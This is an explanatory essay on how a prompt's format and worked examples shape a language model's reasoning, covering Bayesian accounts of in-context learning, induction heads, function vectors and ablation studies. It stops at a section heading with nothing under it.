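# How a prompt's format and worked examples shape a language model's reasoning

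## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. A person writes a prompt, and the model continues it. The prompt may contain only a question, or it may put solved examples before the question. The examples affect what the continuation looks like and how often its answer is right. A stronger claim is that if the examples keep one consistent format and argue deductively, the model's own reasoning will stay valid.

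The companies that sell these models publish advice close to this claim. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples as a reliable way to steer the format, tone and structure of output from its model, Claude, and credits a few well-made ones with improving accuracy and consistency. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends consistent formatting across examples, accompanied by clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Neither company promises valid reasoning. Accuracy concerns final answers, and a model can reach a right answer through bad steps, so anyone testing the stronger claim must first define its terms.

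### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, and in ordinary use these no longer change. For the token at position $t$, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A sampling rule then picks one token, and the program adds it to the end of the text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. The network then computes probabilities for position $t+1$, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far.

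The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 make a continuation with probability 0.36. Changing the text before them can change all three probabilities, which is how a prompt influences the output. The calculation is the same whether a person typed the earlier tokens or the model generated them, so a number that the model wrote on line two is part of the context for line three, just as the numbers in the question are.

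### Three versions of one prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made solved examples a standard way to give a model a task. They gave a few to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and it handled the next case "simply by predicting what comes next", without any change to those weights. They called this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone.

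An exemplar is a solved example in the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts several exemplars before the question. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no exemplars, only an instruction or the bare question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one exemplar and 71.2% with more.

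Exemplars of this kind, which give a question and then its answer, worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote out the intermediate reasoning between the question and the answer, and called it a chain of thought. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no exemplars and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question.

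For a small problem about chairs, the three versions look like this:

| Version | Text of the prompt | A continuation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | *Problem:* A pond has 9 ducks. 4 leave and 6 arrive. How many are there now? *Solution:* The answer is 11. *Problem:* A shop has 30 chairs. It sells 12, then receives 4 boxes of 5. How many does it have now? *Solution:* | The answer is 38. |
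| Worked exemplar | The same two problems, but the first solution reads: The pond starts with 9 ducks. After 4 leave, there are 9 − 4 = 5. After 6 arrive, there are 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | The shop starts with 30 chairs. After it sells 12, there are 30 − 12 = 18. The boxes hold 4 × 5 = 20. After they arrive, there are 18 + 20 = 38. The answer is 38. |
| Zero-shot | *Problem:* A shop has 30 chairs. It sells 12, then receives 4 boxes of 5. How many does it have now? *Solution:* Let's think step by step. | Working in whatever layout training has made likely, with or without a clear closing phrase. |

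With the bare exemplar, the model has to produce the final number almost at once, whereas with working, 18 and 20 are already in the context when it has to produce 38. The worked exemplar also supplies a closing phrase, "The answer is", which a grading program can search for. The zero-shot version lacks one, so Kojima and colleagues prompted the model a second time with the original prompt, the reasoning it had written, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They called this second prompt self-augmented because part of it is the model's own output. Reasoning models are trained to write long working before they answer, so they do this without the extra sentence.

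Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution written in ordinary sentences, in the problem writer's own style. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution computes 24 for May and adds 48 to get 72. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the set if the two answers agreed. The team avoided batches of problems built on one template, and estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain a serious error.

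Kojima and colleagues ran all the versions on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. It solved 10.4% of the problems zero-shot, 15.6% with eight bare exemplars, 40.7% with "Let's think step by step", and 48.7% with eight worked exemplars. So the bare exemplars raised accuracy by about 5 points, and the written working raised it by 30 or more. The model is long obsolete, so these figures are only of historical interest.

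Scores on an old public benchmark should also be interpreted with some care. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model whose training data held thousands of similar problems may solve a new one through familiarity, and that a model trained on the test items may just recall the answers. They add that audits of several benchmarks have found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and that correcting these can change how models rank.

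### Where a preference between continuations comes from

A few exemplars never fully specify a task. The duck problem above fits the rule "subtract what leaves, add what arrives", but it also fits "subtract the second number in the text, add the third", which gives the wrong answer for the chairs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one continuation or generalisation over others that fit the evidence equally well.

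In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which rule a model prefers by writing prompts whose exemplars fit more than one. In one prompt, the eight exemplars labelled 1 were positive film reviews and the eight labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could follow either sentiment or topic. The team then tested the model on reviews where the two rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant, and measured the share of its labels that matched each rule. The two shares add up to 1, so a half each would mean no preference. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

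Those exemplars fit sentiment and topic equally well, so the model's preference for sentiment came from its training. Si and colleagues tried several ways to override such preferences: label words that name the intended feature ("short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1), a templated explanation after each exemplar, or an instruction at the top that states the rule. When the intended feature was not the dataset's usual one (length instead of sentiment, for example), text-davinci-002 followed it on 30.5% of the test items by default, averaged over features and datasets. An instruction added 24.2 points, and explanations added 33.8. The older davinci model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, started at 46.9%. Explanations added 14.3 points there, but the instruction lowered the figure by 2.4. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison isn't clean, but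 an instruction seems to help only if the model has been trained to follow instructions, while exemplars with explanations depend less on that training.

An instruction and a set of exemplars in the context can give a model the same task, but the model may use mostly different components to perform it. For example, a model can get the task "name the capital" from a sentence that asks for the capital or from a list of countries and capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified, for each kind of prompt, the 20 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that did most to make the model perform the task. The two kinds of prompt had only 4 of the 20 heads in common in two Llama models with 8 billion weights, and 7 in two smaller models.

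Whether a fact is in a model's weights or its context can also measurably affect how well the model uses it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, or in the context. Each fact named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the test asked for the name that matched a description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning and close to perfect with the facts in context.

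Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison between fine-tuning and in-context learning using artificial languages, which are sets of digit strings that follow a grammar. They measured shared inductive bias by the correlation between the probabilities the model assigned to strings under each method. The two methods agreed while the model had only partly learned the language, and agreed less as it improved. A model can therefore respond differently to a pattern in its prompt than it would after training on the same pattern.

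The claim about format and deduction concerns the bias that worked examples in the context give a model. This bias always acts on top of the bias in the model's weights, and often alongside an instruction.

### Coherent, valid, correct, faithful

People use "good reasoning" for at least four different properties. A four-line solution to the chair problem has all of them, let us suppose:

1. The shop sells 12 of its 30 chairs, so 30 − 12 = 18 remain.
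2. The 4 boxes hold 4 × 5 = 20 chairs.
3. Together that makes 18 + 20 = 38 chairs.
4. The answer is 38.

Coherence means that the steps come in an order in which later ones build on earlier ones. If line 3 is moved to the top, the solution is no longer coherent, because it adds 18 and 20 before showing where they come from. The arithmetic and the answer are still right. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, observe that many researchers treat coherence as a kind of validity. They separate the two because a step may follow from the problem even when the solution doesn't state its grounds. They also find coherence more subjective to judge, since people differ on which trivial steps a solution may leave out.

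Validity means that a step follows logically from the premises and earlier steps it uses. If the lines are put back in order, but line 1 reads 30 − 12 = 16 and line 2 reads 4 × 5 = 22, then line 3 becomes 16 + 22 = 38, and the solution reaches the right answer through two false steps. A grader who looks only at the last line would give it full marks. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in right answers and found two that got there by luck. Faulty working behind correct answers is far more common on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The smaller models that Wei and colleagues tried wrote what they called "fluent but illogical" chains of thought, which have the form of reasoning without validity.

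A step can be valid but start from a wrong fact, as line 1 would if it started from 31 chairs and correctly subtracted 12. Such a step lacks what Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness.

Correctness refers only to the answer. If lines 1 and 2 stay the same but line 3 reads "The shop gained 20 chairs and lost 12, so it has 20 − 12 = 8 more than before," line 4 gives 8. Every step is true and follows from the earlier ones, but the answer is wrong because the question asked how many chairs the shop has. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, looked for this kind of failure in 2,598 responses from three models to questions that require combining several facts. Human annotators judged separately whether every step had support in the evidence and the earlier steps, whether the working addressed the question and established the submitted answer, and whether that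 answer was correct. Of the 484 responses with wrong answers, 132 had support for every step. In one, the model worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, then submitted *Please Give* as the film with the older director.

Nwadike and colleagues define validity to include consistency with the final conclusion. The narrower, step-by-step sense is more useful here because it lets us say that valid steps led to a wrong answer. How closely valid steps are associated with correct answers varies with the task. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) cites experiments on mazes, where a program can check every step. In those experiments, the validity of a fine-tuned model's working did not correlate with the correctness of its answer.

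Faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. To make the chair solution fail on this count, leave all four lines exactly as they stand. Suppose only that the problem was in the model's training data, and that the model got 38 from there and would have given it whatever the lines above said. No reader could tell from the text. Nwadike and colleagues propose a test by intervention: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes with it. If line 1 now leaves 17 chairs and the model still ends on 38, the lines are weak evidence about how it got there. (Some authors use "faithful" for text that agrees with its source, as Lee and Hockenmaier note. That is closer to groundedness.)

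### The four premises

With these terms, the claim can be stated as an argument with four premises. The first two are about how a model uses its context. If they hold, the output resembles the exemplars, but its reasoning may still be invalid. The third premise links resemblance to validity, and the fourth extends validity from one step to the next.

1. *A model's predictions shift towards continuing the patterns in its context.* After the worked duck problem, "The shop starts with" becomes a likelier opening than a bare number.

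2. *Those patterns include the shape of worked reasoning, and not only surface wording.* The model does more than reuse "starts with" and "after". It states what the problem gives, performs one operation at a time and carries each result forward, including on a problem that needs a multiplication the exemplar never showed.

3. *Text that keeps this shape is more often valid.* Among the continuations a model might write for the chair problem, those with this shape contain fewer false steps than those without it.

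4. *Each sound step becomes context that supports the next.* Once "30 − 12 = 18" is on the page, the model can use the 18 without having to work it out again. Nwadike and colleagues describe written steps in these terms, as a record of partial results on which later computation depends.

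## Why a model continues the pattern it is given

Researchers have offered two explanations for Premise 1, that a model tends to continue the patterns in its context. In the statistical explanation, the prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. In the mechanical explanation, parts of the network find earlier patterns in the text and continue them. Both could be true, since the mechanism might be how a network carries out the statistics, but different experiments are relevant to each.

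### The prompt as evidence about a document

During pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large body of text, a model learns to predict the next token in documents such as biographies, recipes and exam solutions. Each kind of document has its own conventions, so the model predicts better if it takes account of which kind it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that in-context learning is a by-product of this. Their example is a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so the first two sentences are good evidence that the text is a biography and that Curie's nationality comes next.

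Xie and colleagues call the hidden property of the document a concept. For a finite list of concepts, their formula is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is what would come next in a document of that kind. The second is how probable that kind of document is, given the prompt. To calculate this probability, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each kind by its likelihood (the probability of the prompt's text in a document of that kind) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

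Suppose, using invented numbers, that every document is either a "worked solution", with a prior of 0.2, or a "bare guess", with a prior of 0.8. The probability that a problem has a stepwise solution is 0.6 in the first kind of document and 0.1 in the second. After one stepwise exemplar, "worked solution" has a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and "bare guess" has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the posterior for "worked solution" is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. Each further stepwise exemplar multiplies the odds of "worked solution" by 6 again.

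| Stepwise exemplars in the prompt | Posterior for "worked solution" | Probability that the next solution is stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The last column gives the formula's result, which after two exemplars is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. A few exemplars are therefore enough to change the prediction a lot, as stated in premise 1. But no number of exemplars can raise it above 0.6, because that is how often documents of that kind have stepwise solutions. Similarly, if some fraction of the stepwise solutions in the training data contain a false step, a predictor that assigns probability 1 to being inside a stepwise solution will still give false steps that much probability.

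Real prompts also differ from real documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each transition between exemplars is improbable under the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that in-context learning still works, in the limit of many exemplars, if the evidence for the right concept inside each exemplar outweighs the misleading evidence at the transitions. Longer exemplars help because they contain more evidence per transition. By this reasoning, a worked solution identifies its kind of document better than a bare answer does, even if the model makes no other use of the working. The proof also depends on format, because it assumes that the delimiter between exemplars, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than another.

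The proof assumes an ideal predictor that has fitted its training distribution exactly, and documents drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that step through unseen states and emit a token at each). To test it, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars. It did not rise when the training data came from a single concept, when the transitions in the data were random, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data. Reordering the same four exemplars changed accuracy by 10–40%. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt.

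This is a good demonstration that next-token prediction *can* produce in-context learning, but as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

### Repetition as the simplest reading

The failure on unseen concepts makes the theory hard to apply to large models, which often follow patterns that no training document contained. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the fixed list of concepts with an open-ended one. In their theory, a grammar generates documents by combining reusable operations, such as "name the capital of x" or "do the following for each item in a list". A prompt can then require a combination that never occurred in training, as long as the individual operations did.

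A prompt that lists countries, each followed by its capital, could have been produced in several ways. The names could be random and the pairs a coincidence. The process could alternate between naming the largest city and naming the capital, in countries where the two are the same. Or it could repeat one operation, "name the capital", for each country. Hahn and Goyal measure the complexity of each explanation by its description length, the number of nodes in the tree of operations that generates the list. Under their grammar, shorter descriptions have a higher guaranteed minimum probability. Repeating the single operation has the shortest description, so an ideal predictor expects the next country to be followed by its capital.

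Their first theorem limits the number of mistakes. Take the prompts with no exemplars, one exemplar, two, and so on up to $n$ items, and count the wrong completions. On average over the choice of items, the total is at most of the order of

$$R_n + D[\tau_\phi]$$

where $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the description length of the task and $R_n$, the iteration complexity, measures how much longer the description becomes when the operation repeats $n$ times. If the language has an easy way to express repetition, $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, and the error rate falls to zero as the prompt gets longer. A complicated task takes more exemplars than a simple one.

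The theorem holds for any regularly structured prompt, including unusual ones, but the bound is tighter for prompts that resemble natural text. In this theory, regularity matters most, and familiarity helps the model pick up the pattern faster.

A second theorem deals with intermediate steps in tasks that apply one function and then another, such as a multiplication followed by an addition. A predictor that must answer at once has to identify the combined function. If the exemplars show the intermediate result, the predictor can identify each function separately, and the bound for each step depends only on the description of that function, on average over the other one. This advantage disappears when the exemplars put the working after the answer, because the predictor then has to produce the answer first.

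Hahn and Goyal tested these predictions on small transformers (14 to 85 million weights), the type of network behind current language models. The tasks required applying functions and combinations of functions. Networks trained on data like that of Xie and colleagues failed these tasks. Networks trained on compositional text solved the simple tasks almost perfectly, did worse on tasks with longer descriptions, and did better when the prompt showed intermediate steps. These networks could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same training document.

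This strengthens premise 1 and supports part of premise 2, because a repeated pattern of operations is structure, just as a repeated phrase is. But a short interpretation may still be wrong, like the rule in the duck problem that relies on the order of the numbers.

### What eight bad exemplars should do

If exemplars are evidence about the document, bad exemplars should be evidence for a bad document. Yet in experiments described in the next section, models often perform surprisingly well even when given invalid exemplars, and the Bayesian account needs to explain why.

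Suppose now that the document certainly contains stepwise solutions, and the question is whether they are careful or faulty. Let the prior odds be 199 to 1 in favour of careful, meaning that one such document in 200 is faulty. The prompt has eight faulty exemplars, as many as Kojima and colleagues used in their few-shot prompts for GSM8K. If each exemplar is $r$ times as probable in a faulty document as in a careful one, the odds in favour of careful afterwards are

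$$\frac{199}{r^8}$$

The careful reading remains more probable only if $r$ is below the eighth root of 199, about 1.94. At $r = 1.5$, the odds are nearly 8 to 1 in its favor. At $r = 6$, the ratio from the previous calculation, the odds are more than 8,000 to 1 against it, and it was already less probable after three exemplars.

A ratio below 1.94 is very small for a mistake. Suppose an exemplar says that 9 − 4 = 6. A model that can subtract should give "6" a probability of, say, 0.01 in careful text and 0.2 in faulty text. The ratio for that token is 20, so two such exemplars are enough to overturn prior odds of 199 to 1. The prior odds would have to exceed 25 billion to 1 to still favor careful text after eight of them.

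So the account explains a model's tolerance of bad exemplars only if the model is barely sensitive to their faults, or if its prior for careful reasoning is very strong. The model might be insensitive to a fault because most of the exemplar's text still has the layout, vocabulary and order of a good solution. A very strong prior might come from later training that rewards correct answers. These are quite different explanations. If the model is insensitive to the faults, the exemplars are hardly demonstrating valid reasoning to it.

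Some evidence also suggests that each added exemplar counts for less than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Bayesian model to the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to yes-or-no answers after up to 128 exemplars. The model's predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, but only when evidence was set to grow more slowly than the number of exemplars, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 (a number chosen for illustration), eight exemplars would count as about 2.8, and the careful reading would stay ahead at ratios of up to about 6.5, though it would still lose to the subtraction mistake above.

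### Do models actually update like this?

Bigelow and colleagues' fit is close, but the discount departs from the simplest Bayesian predictor, which would treat the exemplars as independent and count each one in full. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner must satisfy the martingale property, which means that if it draws imaginary observations from its own predictions and updates on them, its later predictions stay the same on average. They found violations of this property in language models, and also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

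Models can calculate probabilities much more accurately if they reason in writing first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight fictional protein classes, the probabilities linking the classes to test results, and the results of up to six tests, and asked for the posterior. Without written reasoning, every model ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below what an exact Bayesian agent reached. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior whenever a formula could give it. This is encouraging for probability calculations, but it provides little evidence for or against Xie and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns an inference about the kind of text being read that the network makes implicitly each time it predicts a token.

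Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, studied those implicit predictions. To know the correct posterior exactly, they defined a miniature programming language with five instructions that move along a tape of bits, flip a bit, or loop. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs with up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs a higher prior. In one task, the model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it sees the program's output so far and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end. To compute the exact reference, they eliminate every program that disagrees with the prompt and add up the prior weights of the rest.

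A model scores 1 if its probabilities match the reference, and 0 if they are as far from it as possible. Pressing one of three keys (0, 1 and end) at random scores exactly 0.5. Of the 46 models whose probabilities Ozelim and Zenil could read, 45 scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.51. Their answers were much better than their probabilities. The most accurate got 92% of the hidden-program questions right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol got 86% right but scored 0.33. On average, the models got 62% right after eight examples, while the reference got them all right after five.

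This result shouldn't be read as "worse than guessing", because the prompt said that one fixed program had produced the examples but didn't reveal the programming language or the prior. A model with a different idea of what programs are like would score badly even if it updated perfectly. Ozelim and Zenil also selected the tasks to cover a range of lengths and difficulties, and on those tasks the reference itself predicted the next symbol worse than random keystrokes did. In the second task, 89% of the measured distance came from predictions of when the output ends. When they left out the end symbol, 69 of 80 runs were still below the random-keystroke level, but the gap shrank to about a third of its size.

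The pattern of mistakes is more telling than the score, I would say to anyone tempted to rest the case on that one number.

Of the wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output shown in the prompt. That share was 70% after eight examples, and models tended to copy the most recent output. Across 98 runs, an extra example turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. The exact reference went from right to wrong about once for every nine changes from wrong to right, only within the first two examples, and it always recovered. The models' reversals suggest that they were partly continuing the surface pattern of the examples, though some prior might also produce such reversals, so they don't refute every Bayesian account. This is consistent with premise 1, although the pattern the models continued was often the wrong one.

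Ozelim and Zenil also varied the prompt's format for five of the models. Rewording the instruction changed the score by at most 0.041, and shuffling the examples made almost no difference. Replacing the full stop that marked the end of an output with an "x" had a large effect on four of the five models, and in one it cut the distance from the reference from 0.469 to 0.229 bits. A different chat template (the fixed text that a program wraps around a user's message) raised some scores by as much as 0.26, but accuracy fell to between 0 and 11%. The template had broken the models' output format, so the measuring program found no usable probabilities for the three symbols and recorded them as equally likely, which scores better than these models normally do. Anyone who measures the effect of format should therefore check that the model still produces usable answers after the change.

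### Heads that find what came next

The Bayesian account describes a model's predictions but not the mechanism that computes them. Attention heads, which move information between positions, are part of that mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one type, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

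This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "The pond starts with 9 ducks" and the model has just written "The shop starts".

1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of "with" in the duck problem therefore also carries the information that "starts" came just before.
2. At the new "starts", the induction head searches the context for a position that carries "starts" as its predecessor, and finds "with".
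3. It copies "with" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. They also found that some of these heads respond to approximate matches, so that something similar to A leads to something similar to B. Following a reasoning template requires at least this kind of approximate matching, because an exact copy of the duck problem would continue "The shop starts with" with 9, while the chair problem needs 30.

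Olsson and colleagues' evidence comes from 34 transformers that they followed through training. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement came sooner too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and they describe their case that induction heads account for most in-context learning as preliminary and indirect.

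### Vectors that carry a task

Copying can't explain how a model names the opposite of a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they could take out of one prompt and put into another. For the task of giving antonyms, they proceeded as follows:

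1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct antonym pairs and recorded the average output of each attention head.
2. They shuffled the answers in those prompts, so that the pairs no longer showed any consistent task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
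4. They repeated this across tasks, picked the heads with the largest effect (10 of the 448 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights), and added up those heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector.

They then added the vector to the network's internal state at the last token of a prompt with no exemplars. Over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten exemplars. Adding a single vector can therefore produce much of the same effect as a set of exemplars.

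The vector also worked with other formats. Across 20 other prompt templates, it raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, a smaller gain than with the original template. It even led the model to produce antonyms in the middle of ordinary sentences. This suggests that the network represents the task partly separately from the prompt's format.

Layout may still affect where that representation forms. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens in prompts with eight exemplars. The effective ones came almost entirely from the colon that introduces an answer. The same was true of task vectors, a closely related kind of representation. Researchers take task vectors from the network's whole internal state at a position, without first selecting heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in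 the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). A consistent marker before each answer may thus give the network a fixed place to form its representation of the task. However, function vectors failed to produce the zero-shot effect in Google's Gemma 3 models.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the importance of the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights by disabling one type while sparing the heads that scored highest on the other. Disabling function-vector heads clearly lowered few-shot accuracy, but in models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

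This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads matter more in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt measured whether the model gets the next exercise right. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training. They speculate that simple copying helps a network learn the more abstract mechanism.

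All these tasks are simple, and most need only a word or two as an answer. The results include a function vector for "give the opposite", but they do not show that one exists for "reason validly", which is a very different task.

### Copying that amounts to deduction

For some problems, copying the right thing at the right time is valid reasoning. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained very small transformers on chains of implications. A prompt gives five rules in random order, such as C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, and a goal, here A>F. If the goal follows from the rules, the model has to write out the chain A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F and then 1. If the chain breaks before it reaches the goal, the answer is 0.

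A network with two layers and one attention head in each learned this from 3,072 examples and got practically all of 1,024 new ones right. (Only about a fifth of the training runs got there within the first 250 passes through the data.) The network is small enough for Maltoni and Ferrara to trace what it does:

- To complete a rule after writing "A>", the second layer searches the prompt for a rule that begins with A, finds A>B, and copies B.
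- To start the next step, it searches for a rule that begins with B, and copies that B to the front of the new step.
- To decide the answer, it checks whether F, the end of the query, is among the ends of the steps it has written.

The first two operations work much like induction heads. On 4,096 new problems, the second layer directed more than 99% of its attention to the correct position for both operations. Every step is valid, and the network needs no separate component to check validity, because in this notation the next copy is also the correct deduction. The circuit relies on rules always occupying the same positions, since it uses position to tell the beginning of a rule from its end. It also depends on its own output, because it looks up each new rule from the last letter it wrote. A wrong letter would send it down the wrong chain, which a later section discusses.

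The method failed without the written chain. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a larger, six-layer network on 150,000 examples to output only the 1 or 0. It memorised the training problems and was close to chance on new ones. A small network did succeed without a chain on an earlier version of the data, but only by counting letters, because problems with the answer 0 always contained one extra letter.

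It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that if a small transformer solves a logical problem in one way, that doesn't show that larger ones do the same. They review studies of pretrained models with up to 27 billion weights, which find separate stages for retrieving rules, processing them and producing an answer. But those studies use problems with only one or two steps, on which the models are often right just 70–80% of the time, and they often can't rule out that the stages are an elaborate statistical shortcut. One of the studies, on syllogisms, also found that knowledge from pretraining contaminates the circuit. So when an argument's premises conflict with what a model learned in training, the model may continue patterns from its training as well as the one in the prompt.

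## Which parts of a worked example matter

Premise 2 is that a model learns the structure of worked reasoning from its exemplars, not only their wording. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they damage one part of every exemplar, leave the rest alone, and measure how far accuracy falls. Most of these experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so the scores are out of date. The differences between prompts are still informative, though they depend on a model's training.

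### Labels chosen at random

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts with 16 examples that contained no reasoning, only a text and its label, such as a film review and the word "positive". They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They then replaced each label with one drawn at random from the permitted set, so the examples no longer showed which reviews were positive. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

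When a task has two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right, so Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score with no exemplars. On multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from correct exemplars.

Other properties of the exemplars mattered more. Replacing the texts with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models that had to predict a label from a text. The format of pairing each text with a label also mattered. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the exemplars were about as useful as none, or worse. One small model trained specifically to learn from exemplars kept 95% of their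 benefit on classification even when random sentences were paired with randomly assigned labels.

These are averages, and single datasets can behave differently. On a set of financial news sentences, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) also found differences between tasks when it compared intact exemplars with exemplars with all nouns removed. It used five exemplars at a time and a newer model, OLMo 3, which is open and has 7 billion weights. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the model scored 82.0 with no exemplars, 87.0 with intact ones and 86.5 with noun-free ones. On a harder test of whether one text implies another, intact exemplars raised the score from 63.0 to 66.2, but noun-free ones raised it only to 63.6.

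A worked solution has more parts to examine than a one-word label, because its numbers, words, order or logic can be wrong.

### Leah's chocolates

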